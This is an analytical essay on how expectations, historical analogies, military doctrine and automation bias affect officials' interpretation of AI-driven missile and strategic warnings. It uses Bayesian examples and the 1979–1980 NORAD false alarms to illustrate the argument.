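# How bias, historical analogy and doctrine affect the way national security officials read AI-driven warnings

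## What AI-driven warning is and who has to read it

In military and intelligence work, a warning is a message meant to tell someone who can act on it that a harmful event may be coming or under way. Machines have helped produce warnings since the Cold War. For example, a satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine, a computer calculates where the rocket is going, and a screen in a command post shows an alert. This older kind of warning, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, is called automated warning. A warning is AI-driven when it is wholly or partly produced or ranked by a machine-learning system, which is software that learns patterns from data.

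Somebody usually has to decide what an alert means. Officials' decisions are shaped by their expectations about the adversary, their memories of earlier crises that seem similar, and their professional training in how wars start. Political scientists have studied these influences for half a century, but they know much less about what happens when the alert comes from an algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited.

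### From sensor to decision

The American warning chain for missile attack is unusually well documented. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the country's nuclear forces, set out its warning procedures in a 2011 instruction, which it may since have replaced. Hayes (2026) goes through the redacted text in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. The instruction divides warning into three tasks. Detection means picking out a launch from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means working out, from features such as position and direction, whether the launch threatens American interests. Notification means telling command centres who, what, when and where, by computer link or by voice. Each task produces some anomalous reports. Operators can adjust the number, though this makes the task somewhat less effective, and STRATCOM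 concedes that they can never eliminate such reports.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, gave times in minutes for the steps that follow a Russian launch. The table is based on his *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019). NORAD is the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attack on North America.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Who has to judge it |
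|---|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the rocket plume and transmits the data | Early-warning teams at NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon's command centre |
| 4 | The teams report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high | The commanders of NORAD and STRATCOM |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the President and connect the advisers they can reach | The President and advisers |
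| 9 to 10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the threat, the options and their consequences, and recommends one | The President |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight | The early-warning teams again |
| 10 to 17 | Briefers update the President, who deliberates | The President |
| 27 to 30 | The first warheads land | |

The crews have about three minutes, the briefing takes about one, and the President has perhaps seven. These figures come from one expert's reconstruction of one scenario, but the outline matches other accounts. NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, says the whole system has 18 to 28 minutes at most. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes the same emergency conference and notes that only the President has the authority to order a launch. According to Blair, the advisers on the line listen passively unless the President asks for their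 views.

The radars meet what STRATCOM calls dual phenomenology, the requirement that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles confirm an attack. On Blair's timeline they do so only after the President's first briefing, so that briefing rests on the satellites. Detail is also lost at each step. A satellite operator sees a track on a screen, a commander gets one of three words, and the President hears a colleague on the telephone. Any number that an algorithm attached to the track would reach the President only if the people at each step passed it on.

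The crews at the bottom of the chain deal mostly with false alarms. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports about 1,200 false alarms for each real missile launch. SBIRS, the Space-Based Infrared System, is the satellite network that watches for launches. C4ISRNET, a defence-technology outlet, reports that Space Force personnel track thousands of potential missile incidents each month. The manufacturer Northrop Grumman claims that its machine-learning filter removes 80 percent of the false tracks. If that held for all 1,200, crews would still face about 240 false tracks for each real launch, and nearly all real launches are tests or satellite launches.

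The next step is fusion, which merges data from different sensors into one picture. The Space Force is replacing the ground system that does this. Sodders writes in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that the aim is to gather data from old and new satellites and ground sensors, and to get the result to commanders fast. Space Operations Command announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado had accepted new data processing for the system in September 2025.

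### Three settings with different clocks

Officials want warning of more than nuclear attack. In air and missile defence, the crew of a battery or a warship has seconds to minutes to decide whether a track is an airliner, a friendly fighter or an incoming missile. Because short-range missiles arrive so quickly, American commanders in a theatre of war have adopted what STRATCOM calls "assured" warning, which means they accept more false reports in order to get the fastest ones. A false report does little harm if the crew of a battery only takes cover, but firing at the wrong aircraft cannot be undone.

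For nuclear early warning, where there are only minutes to respond, STRATCOM requires warnings to be accurate and unambiguous as well as timely, because a false report could lead to a nuclear launch.

Strategic warning of a war, a coup or a crisis covers days to months, though STRATCOM's definition ranges from minutes to "longer" than days, an ambiguity that Hayes criticises. Its readers are the intelligence analysts who write assessments and the ministers and officials who receive them. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) describes its purpose as giving policymakers as much time as possible to respond. An analyst with three weeks can ask for new satellite images, consult a colleague or wait, but three weeks is also long enough for an agency to settle on a view and defend it. It is therefore risky to apply findings from one setting to another. An experiment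 in which people identify aircraft under time pressure shows little about how an intelligence service persuades itself that a war is not coming.

### What a machine-learning system reports

A rule-based system follows conditions written by people. It might raise an alert if a heat source exceeds a certain brightness and keeps moving for a certain number of seconds. When it goes wrong, an engineer can find the rule responsible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) contrasts this with a machine-learning system, which works from patterns in data. Engineers give the system many examples, often with labels such as "missile" and "not a missile", and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and usually nobody can work out what it is by examining those numbers.

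An AI warning system often attaches a confidence score to its answer. If a well-calibrated system labels tracks "missile, 0.9", about nine in ten of them turn out to be missiles. The reader can rely on the score only if someone has checked the system's scores against real outcomes, and only for tracks that resemble the ones checked. A new type of rocket or a deliberate deception may get a high score that is a poor guide to whether it is a missile.

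The score also measures something narrower than what the officer has to decide. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may be good at detecting a launch, but deciding whether the launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context that the system may lack. A score of 0.9 for "missile" is therefore very different from a score of 0.9 for "attack". Under Bayes' rule, how far the missile score should raise the officer's estimate of an attack depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. The word "confidence" can confuse matters further, because it is used for both the software's score and the crew's own verdict of none, medium or high.

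Nobody can check the score against outcomes for nuclear attack. Horowitz observes that there is no large dataset of nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train a system on simulated ones, which raises the risk of a hidden flaw. Real launches, however, are fairly common, and Agahi mentions comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with known signatures. False alarms are even more common, so a filter for false tracks can learn from real data. The designers of a system meant to recognise an attack would have to invent the attacks. They would presumably draw on what their own military believes about how the enemy would open a war, so doctrine could shape the alert before any officer reads it.

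Strategic warning has a milder form of the same problem. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that wars and coups are rare, that their triggers can be random, and that researchers have collected conflict data unsystematically, with gaps for whole regions. They also note that many crises depend on the choice of one leader, who may be impulsive or hiding his intentions. More data of the usual sort would not solve that second problem.

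### What is in use by late 2026

The clearest example of AI in wide military use is the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that combines drone video, satellite imagery, radar, signals intelligence and documents. US Central Command's version used 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around a possible target in live video, an analyst confirms or rejects the label, and another algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike the target. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users ask questions in ordinary words and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

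Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that gives a person assessments or options to accept or reject. It is primarily a targeting tool, but it matters for warning because commanders also use it to follow what an adversary is doing, and because an analyst looking at a yellow box must decide whether to accept it, as a watch officer must with an alert. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official who said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Every American combatant command already had the system by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that an October 1 licence opened it to the whole Marine Corps.

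CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the figures it cites are about speed and volume: more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and an exercise in which about 20 people matched a targeting cell that had once needed over 2,000. Neither figure measures how often a yellow box is wrong or how often an analyst notices. If anything, the second is a reason to worry, because fewer people are left to catch errors.

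Other armed forces have their own systems. Kahn and colleagues list Gospel and Lavender, which Israel used to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, and Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which Ukraine uses to combine battlefield sensor data. They add that most military systems of this type are still in development. According to early reports, Israeli operators approved Lavender's suggestions within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept.

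Claims about AI for strategic warning have less evidence behind them. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite Raven Sentry, a US military tool that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, and the company Rhombus Power, whose AI "reportedly" foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Both examples come from press accounts. A correct prediction also proves little unless we know how often the same tool predicted wars that never happened. Balakrishnan and colleagues themselves concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints, and that people still did most of this work. They expected the technology to change quickly, but they attributed the problem mostly to missing data, which better models do not supply by themselves.

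Little is public about AI in nuclear early warning. Agahi describes the American systems as semi-automated, with human operators who interpret what comes in. Northrop had planned to have its filter in operation in 2025, but in November 2026 Agahi still described it as something that would help if it succeeded. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that the command's chief said the Pentagon is integrating AI while it modernises its nuclear forces, but gives no details. The most specific document is a request to industry, which shows what the Pentagon wants to buy but not what it has. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, asked for software that turns radar, video, satellite and intelligence data into "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds,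 and preferably two. The alerts should be able to feed an analyst who decides, a person who only supervises, or a fully automated process.

Horowitz finds too little evidence to support even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. Faster detection might give leaders more time to think, but people who trust the machine might also stop checking it for mistakes. He expects militaries to be cautious because they want their systems to work and because the governments of several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control.

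### Names for the ways of misreading

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. In an error of commission, the person follows the system's mistake. For example, a radar operator reports an incoming missile because the screen labels an object as a missile, even though a second sensor shows nothing. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when an analyst sees tanks being loaded onto trains but files no report.

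Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even where it is more reliable than the alternative. For example, a watch officer might trust his own eye over a filter with a better record than his. Horowitz suggests that the two tendencies tend to come at different stages. In his conceptual model, users overrate a new technology and stop checking it, but later, once it has improved, they may go on distrusting it for longer than it deserves.

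Confirmation bias is the general tendency to seek, notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. For example, an analyst convinced that the neighbour's army is only on exercise takes each new troop movement as part of the exercise. Selective trust is confirmation bias towards a system's output. The same analyst cites the model's risk score while it is low, but calls the model unreliable once the score rises.

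Overconfidence means being more certain of a judgement than one's accuracy justifies. An analyst is overconfident if he puts the chance of invasion at 90 percent in each of ten crises and only six invasions follow. Groupthink occurs when a close group drifts towards agreement while its members keep their doubts to themselves. For example, an adviser on the emergency conference may suspect a faulty sensor but stay quiet because everyone who spoke before him described an attack.

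Doctrine is an organisation's official or settled teaching on how wars start, how adversaries behave and how its own forces should respond. It is not a bias, and officials need it because nobody can work out the meaning of a launch from first principles in three minutes. But it also affects what looks odd to them. An officer whose service teaches that enemy submarines would put to sea before any attack will doubt an alert that arrives while they are in port. Whether that doubt prevents a mistake or wastes time depends on whether the teaching is right.

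In a real incident, it is hard to tell why a watch officer accepted a false alert during a tense week. He may have relied on the machine, or he may have already expected an attack and welcomed an alert that fit his expectation. The report that goes up the chain looks the same in both cases. To separate the two explanations, researchers need an experiment that either holds the advice constant and varies its source, or records what people believed before they received the advice.

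## How expectations, analogies and doctrine shape the reading of a warning

### Signals and noise

Scholars studied why officials misread warnings long before AI-driven warnings existed, and many started from Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) tried to explain how a country with so many warnings could be so unprepared. She distinguished signals, the clues that point to the danger actually coming, from noise, the much larger mass of information that is irrelevant or points elsewhere.

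*Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) quotes her main findings. Analysts in separate military services had enough relevant material, but also "a plethora of irrelevant" material. Messages that later looked like plain warnings of an air raid on Hawaii were ambiguous in December 1941, and a few fitted such a raid badly. There was also good evidence for every wrong interpretation.

Nobody can sort signals from noise with certainty until the event has happened. Before then, an analyst has to sort them by some expectation of what is likely. The foreword to Wohlstetter's book attributes the surprise at Pearl Harbor to "a poverty of expectations."

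A better filter can remove only some kinds of noise. Software can usefully remove solar glare from a satellite feed, for example. But much of the noise in 1941 was genuine information about Japan that fitted several possible attacks. No one could have filtered it out without some idea of where Japan would strike.

### How beliefs take in new evidence

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Robert Jervis (1968) proposed that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories and images they already hold. He expected them to do this more when the information is more ambiguous and when they are more confident in the theory. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, he added a third condition, their commitment to the established view.

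Part of Jervis's evidence came from a playing-card experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman. They briefly showed people cards, some of which had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise these than normal cards, and at first sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Once they had correctly identified one odd card, they recognised others much faster. Jervis concluded that in politics, a mistake is hardest to correct when people have no concept for what they are facing, and easiest when they have the concept but think nobody currently fits it. British and French statesmen in the 1930s knew that a leader could have unlimited ambitions, as Napoleon had, but they did not think Hitler was such a leader.

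Jervis also doubted that wishful thinking explains as much as people suppose. In the 1960s, US officials wanted to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but they read ambiguous evidence as a sign that it wasn't, because that was what they expected. If he is right, officials' expectations can lead them to read an alert as an attack even if they dread war, or to dismiss it even if they fear being caught off guard.

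Richards Heuer applied psychology to intelligence work in articles he wrote for CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) calls an analyst's set of expectations a mindset and treats it as unavoidable, since nobody could cope with the volume of incoming data without one. Mindsets form quickly and change slowly. In one experiment he describes, researchers projected blurred photographs of ordinary things, such as a fire hydrant or a dog on grass, and slowly brought them into focus. People who started with a blurrier picture needed the picture to be sharper before they could recognise it, as did people who had looked at the blur for longer. Heuer argues that they had formed a guess from the blur and then fitted the improving picture to it.

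Intelligence analysts work under much the same conditions. They first see a problem when the evidence is poor, then get more in small pieces, none of which is enough to overturn their first guess. Their customers want an explanation within two or three days of an event. Once a judgement is in writing, both the analyst and the agency have a stake in it. Heuer gives the example of specialists on Germany who had to be prodded by more generalist supervisors into accepting that reunification was under way. He later became known for analysis of competing hypotheses, a procedure that requires analysts to compare explanations side by side.

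Officials who receive weak, low-confidence AI alerts for weeks before a crisis might be in the same position as the people who looked at the blurred photographs. This is plausible, but it is a large extrapolation from an experiment that used pictures of fire hydrants. The laboratory studies show that expectations affect perception, but they cannot show that this effect, rather than poor information or office politics, caused any particular intelligence failure.

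Richard Betts, a political scientist, was more pessimistic about reform. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) he argued that in the best-known intelligence failures, the people who collected and analysed the information were less often to blame than the leaders who received it. Leaders are busy and have to act on some view of the adversary, even though the evidence is ambiguous. Betts thought every reform creates problems of its own. If analysts warn more readily, they raise more false alarms and leaders stop listening. If an agency appoints someone to argue the unpopular case, colleagues may treat the argument as a formality. He concluded that some failures are inevitable and that governments should plan to survive them.

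Betts argues persuasively that no reform will end surprise, but he leaves open how often surprise has to happen. A tool that halved the number of failures would be extremely valuable and still consistent with his argument. The historical record does not help much because it undercounts successful warnings. When officials heed a warning, the adversary may call off the attack, and the warning then looks like a false alarm.

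### Analogies and the doctrine that grows out of them

Expectations about an adversary often come from a remembered event. Yuen Foong Khong argued in *Analogies at War* (1992) that comparing the present to a past event helps leaders define the situation, judge the stakes and find a possible response. The comparison then helps them rate the options by their chance of success, morality and dangers.

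Khong's main case is the American decision in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. President Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam with Korea, where the United States had fought from 1950 to 1953. The comparison suggested that the conflict was an invasion from the communist north, that the stakes were high and that intervention could work. It also suggested that China might intervene, as it had in Korea when American forces advanced too far north. Khong argued that this danger explains why the advisers preferred gradual bombing to harsher options. George Ball, a senior State Department official who opposed escalation, pointed to France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954, but he lost the argument.

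Khong provides fairly strong evidence that analogies affected the Vietnam decision, and that leaders weren't just using them to sell a policy they had already chosen. In private records and interviews, officials used the same comparisons when they had no public to persuade. Khong also argued that a mere sales pitch would not explain why they turned down the harsher options. This evidence is weaker when applied to a watch officer with three minutes to judge an alert, because Johnson's advisers had months.

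Pearl Harbor itself later became an analogy. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some American policymakers argued that bombing the Soviet missile sites without warning would be morally like Japan's attack. The comparison helped persuade President Kennedy to choose a naval blockade. But the analogy can also push an official towards action if he remembers the ignored signs of an attack and concludes that a country must never ignore them again.

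Doctrine can turn such a lesson into routine. After a surprise, a service writes the lesson into its manuals and exercises and trains officers who were not there. A junior officer benefits from experience he could not have had, but he may not know how few events the teaching rests on. Jervis describes an experiment in which DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave executives from sales, accounting and production the same business data and asked what was best for the whole company. The executives' answers strongly reflected their own departments, even though they had been told to set the departmental view aside.

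### How far an alarm should change a belief

Probability theory makes it possible to say how much a reader's expectations ought to matter. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds of attack before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, divided by the chance of an alarm if there is none. A hypothetical sensor that catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of peaceful days has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990.

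An officer who thinks the chance of an attack today is 1 in 100,000 starts with odds of 1 to 99,999. After the alarm, the odds are 990 to 99,999, a probability of about 1 percent. The probability is low even with such a good sensor because attacks are so rare. On the officer's estimate, 100,000 days contain one attack, which the sensor almost certainly catches. The other 99,999 days produce about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 101 is real.

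A colleague whose doctrine is that the adversary will attack in exactly this sort of crisis therefore starts at 1 in 100. Her odds go from 1 to 99 up to 990 to 99, or 10 to 1, so for her the same alarm means a 91 percent chance of attack. The two officers reach different answers because they started from different estimates, not because either made a mistake in arithmetic.

| Chance of attack before | What the officer sees | Odds of attack after | Chance of attack after |
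|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | One alarm | 990 to 99,999 | About 1 percent |
| 1 in 100 | One alarm | 990 to 99 | About 91 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | Two alarms from one sensor, which the officer treats as independent | 980,100 to 99,999 | About 91 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | Two alarms from one sensor, where the second only repeats the first | 990 to 99,999 | About 1 percent |

The third row shows a different mistake. The first officer sees a second alarm from the same sensor and multiplies the odds by 990 again, which takes him from 1 percent to about 91 percent. That would be correct only if the causes of the two false alarms were unrelated. Sunlight that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another a few seconds later. If every false alarm repeats, the second alarm adds no evidence. If half of them do, the second alarm roughly doubles the odds, and the officer's estimate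 should be about 2 percent.

This is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology. An infrared satellite and a ground radar rarely go wrong for the same reason, so if the radar were as good as the satellite, the officer could multiply the odds of an attack by 990 twice and correctly arrive at 91 percent. Two AI models that use the same satellite feed don't count as two independent sensors. Even with different feeds, they may make the same mistakes if developers trained both on the same simulated attacks.

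### How likely an attack must be before acting

The right response to a warning depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on the probability of an attack. Taking cover is sensible even if the chance of a missile is 1 percent, but launching nuclear weapons on that chance would be mad, because a needless launch would do far more harm than needlessly taking cover.

Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, that is, of failing to act when the attack is real. Count both costs as losses compared with having made the right choice. Acting is a mistake if there is no attack, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Waiting is a mistake if there is one, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting is better when

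*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is 10 percent. Worst-case doctrine, under which officers plan against the most damaging thing the adversary could do, raises *M*. An officer who thinks a miss is 999 times as bad should act at 0.1 percent. He would then act on the single alarm that left the first officer at 1 percent, and be wrong about 100 times out of 101. That error rate may be acceptable when the action is a battery crew taking shelter.

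For a nuclear launch, *F* includes the harm of starting a nuclear war, and *M* should include only the loss that launching now would prevent. Launching does not save cities from missiles already in flight, so their destruction does not count toward *M*. A leader whose submarines would survive an attack can still retaliate later, so he loses little by waiting and his threshold should be close to 100 percent. A leader with a few missiles at known sites might lose all of them by waiting, so his *M* is larger and his threshold lower, though still not low, because a mistaken launch would be a catastrophe for him too.

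Even an unlikely attack can justify modest precautions. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) applied Bayesian reasoning to the evidence available before Pearl Harbor. It found that the probabilities of different attacks were relatively low, but that the consequences were serious enough for such an analysis to have given decision-makers valuable information. This is a good reason to pass on warnings of unlikely but serious attacks. It is much weaker evidence that the method would have worked in 1941, because anyone who builds such a model now knows which attack came.

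The formula also shows a mistake that worst-case doctrine can lead to. The harm a missed attack would do is a good reason to lower the threshold, but not a reason to think an attack more likely. An officer who does both counts the same fear twice. The designers may have already acted on that fear by making the sensor more sensitive. Suppose it now catches 99.9 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of peaceful days. The likelihood ratio falls from 990 to about 100, so the officer who started at 1 in 100,000 should put the probability of an attack at only 0.1 percent after an alarm. If he doesn't know about the change, he will still put it at 1 percent.

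### When reading through a prior is rational

Interpreting evidence through one's beliefs can be reasonable. Bayes' rule requires a prior, and a reader who ignored hers would be making an error. Jervis made this argument himself and accepted much of it. Scientists would get nowhere if they gave up a well-supported theory at every awkward observation, because most such observations are mistakes. They do sometimes miss discoveries this way. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, decided that this was unreasonable, and so missed the planet Neptune.

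Being wrong does not prove that a person reasoned badly. Jervis compared Winston Churchill, who saw early that Hitler was dangerous, with Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister who tried to appease him. Churchill fitted ambiguous evidence to his theory much as Chamberlain did, rather than studying each Nazi action with an open mind, but his theory happened to be right. People usually diagnose bias from the outcome, which is unreliable when similar reasoning can lead to either a right or a wrong conclusion.

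Still, Jervis thought that decision-makers err more often by holding on to a view than by giving it up too easily. Relying on prior beliefs can be reasonable, but how good a particular prior is depends on where it came from, how it changes with evidence and whether it is independent of the new evidence.

A prior is well founded if it rests on how often something has happened in similar conditions, or on knowledge of what the adversary can do, but not if it rests on a single vivid war or on what suits the organisation. Jervis's example of organisational interest was Allen Dulles, a former CIA director, who claimed that the agency could be objective because it made no policy and owned no weapons. Jervis replied that the CIA had an interest in a view of the world in which espionage mattered. He was also suspicious of beliefs that support the same policy but have little to do with each other.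 In Finland in 1939, people who thought it would be disastrous to grant the Soviet Union a military base also tended to think that Moscow would back down if refused. Both beliefs could have been true, but the danger of granting a base was no evidence that Moscow would back down.

The second officer in the example above started with a prior of 1 in 100. If the sensor stays silent all day, the likelihood ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.999, and she should lower her estimate for that day to about 1 in 9,900. If she instead says that the silence proves how well the enemy is hiding, no evidence can change her belief. An alarm and its absence cannot both make an attack more likely. Silence can still sometimes be a warning, depending on how often a fleet goes quiet when it is not planning an attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell conclude that the Japanese fleet's radio silence in 1941 carried considerable information,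 which analysts misinterpreted. Jervis advised decision-makers to work out before events occur what evidence would count for and against their theories, so that they cannot explain everything away afterwards.

Double counting is harder to spot. An analyst who believes that the adversary is preparing for war reads an ambiguous troop movement as preparation, then cites the movement as further evidence for the belief. Jervis was describing this problem when he wrote that many events give a view less independent support than they seem to. The Soviet RYAN programme of the 1980s, in which Moscow asked intelligence officers abroad to look for signs of a Western nuclear attack, carried the same risk. Machine learning can cause double counting in a new way when developers train a warning system on attacks simulated from doctrine. An officer whose prior expectations rest on the same doctrine counts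 that doctrine twice when he interprets the system's alert, and the display would not show him that he had done so.

None of this produces the correct prior for a nuclear attack, since there is no record from which to calculate a rate. Two careful people can differ by a factor of ten, but they may not need to agree on a number. If an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 990 and the threshold for acting is a 50 percent probability of attack, a single alarm justifies acting only if the prior was above about 1 in 1,000. The two can then argue about whether it was above that level, which is easier. A prior of 1 in 100 per day is too high as a standing belief, since it implies three or four attacks a year, but it could be reasonable for a few hours in a severe crisis.

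Horowitz points out that speed makes people more likely to rely on quick, intuitive judgement than on slow deliberation. Nobody works out priors and thresholds during a missile alert, so officials have to debate them beforehand.

### Trust in the machine and fear of losing the deterrent

The calculation also requires an estimate of the sensor's accuracy, which a reader can get wrong. Suppose the officer with the 1 in 100 prior believes the manufacturer's false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent when the true rate is 1 percent. After an alarm, she will put the chance of attack at 91 percent when it is 50 percent.

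Errors of this sort fit Horowitz's model, in which users first overrate a new technology (the automation bias period) and later distrust it for too long (the trust gap). Disappointments, and perhaps accidents, move users from the first period to the second by lowering their trust while the technology keeps improving. In the third period, called calibration, knowledge and experience bring expectations into line with performance.

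He thinks the danger to nuclear stability is greatest in the automation bias period, especially if enthusiasm brings an algorithm into service before its reliability problems are solved. A future officer in the place of Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged a Soviet satellite alarm to be false, might leave that judgement to the machine. A trust gap is also risky, because officers who distrust a good algorithm may ignore it even when it could show that an alarm is false.

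Horowitz supports the pattern mostly with examples from other technologies. Union generals in the American Civil War distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles even though the weapons were mature, and their distrust probably hurt their army. Survey research from about a decade ago suggested that soldiers on the ground preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones with identical capabilities. He also draws on the "hype cycle", a model used in business to describe how enthusiasm for new products rises and collapses, though he acknowledges that some products, such as DVD players, never went through it.

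These examples make the pattern believable, but they do not show that AI warning systems will follow it. Horowitz is reasoning by analogy, and one could choose other precedents. Knowing which period an organisation is in also requires comparing its trust in a system with the system's real performance, which nobody can measure for nuclear attack. An officer who seems to be in a trust gap may therefore be sensibly cautious. Horowitz allows for something like this when he suggests that slightly too much doubt about a missile-attack detector could be a useful hedge. He also expects people to differ according to their knowledge of AI, and an accident could send a whole organisation back to distrust. The three periods are best taken as a description of possible errors rather than a prediction of when each will occur.

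Horowitz also argues that the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack (its second-strike capability), the less it will want AI systems that are faster but less reliable. He suggests that this may be one reason why senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear functions. North Korea, or even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. There is reason to think he is right. A government that could lose its whole deterrent by waiting has more to lose from a missed attack, so it will have a lower action threshold, accept more false alarms, and benefit more from a machine that saves it a minute.

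AI could also create the insecurity that makes countries want to use it. If algorithms help one country track another's submarines and mobile missile launchers, the second country may lose confidence in its ability to retaliate. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon. Finding a mobile launcher is not enough, because it can move before a weapon arrives, and tracking submarines would take advances in batteries and electronics as well as software. But fear of such tracking can weaken a country's confidence before the capability exists.

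Some considerations complicate the argument. Militaries want control over their most destructive weapons, and a weak nuclear state has as much reason as a strong one to fear an accidental war. The type of government may also matter. Horowitz thinks autocrats who distrust their officers might prefer machines even if their deterrent is secure. And some automation could make waiting easier. Most accounts of Perimeter, a Soviet system, suggest that it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. A leader who trusts such a system has less need to launch on an uncertain alarm, but he takes on the risk that the system itself might be wrong.

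Horowitz presents the link between insecurity and risky automation as an open empirical question, and no one has tested it yet. If the link exists, the governments most likely to automate dangerously will also be the hardest to persuade to keep a human in control of nuclear launches, because they have the most to lose from a delay.

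## Nuclear false alarms and the Soviet search for signs of attack

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union feared for its nuclear deterrent and ran a programme called RYAN, which combined a worldwide search for signs of a Western attack with a computer that estimated how much danger the country was in. Around the same time, American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks. None of these systems used machine learning, but these cases show how officers interpreted a machine's warning when a mistake could have been catastrophic. The evidence is uneven because American officials wrote reports within days, whereas much of the Soviet story comes from people who told it years later.

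### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. In an explanation written for President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said that a simulated attack intended for a test had got into the live warning display. White House aide William Odom (1979) forwarded this explanation in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the warning was false, and they began the procedures for a real raid.

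Officers at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also received data directly from some of the sensors. Within a minute they noticed that this data did not match NORAD's display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The radars were working normally and had detected no missiles, and the infrared satellites had detected no launches. According to Brown, an emergency conference of senior officers concluded in under six minutes that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts up to NORAD's formal verdict.

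Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough to make officers sceptical from the start. Brown did not mention this and credited the sensors. Both explanations may be right, because officers who thought an attack unlikely would have been more inclined to look for evidence against the warning, but they still needed the sensors to provide it.

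Meanwhile ten fighters took off, and so did the President's airborne command post, without him aboard. Carter wrote on Brown's memorandum that the error "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the State Department's *National Security Policy*. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained secretly to Carter after reading that nobody had told America's top leaders about the alarm. The exact fault remained unknown, and NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce it, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents.

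### Random 2s in June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but they still ordered bomber crews to start their engines, as procedures required. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Some minutes later the Pentagon's screens also showed an attack.

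Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), lists three reasons why every command post decided within minutes that the data was wrong: the sensors had detected nothing, the missiles did not appear in any order that a real attack would follow, and different command posts were seeing very different numbers. Brown went further in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), telling Carter that duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning because their boards showed the computer's count beside sensor readings that showed no missiles.

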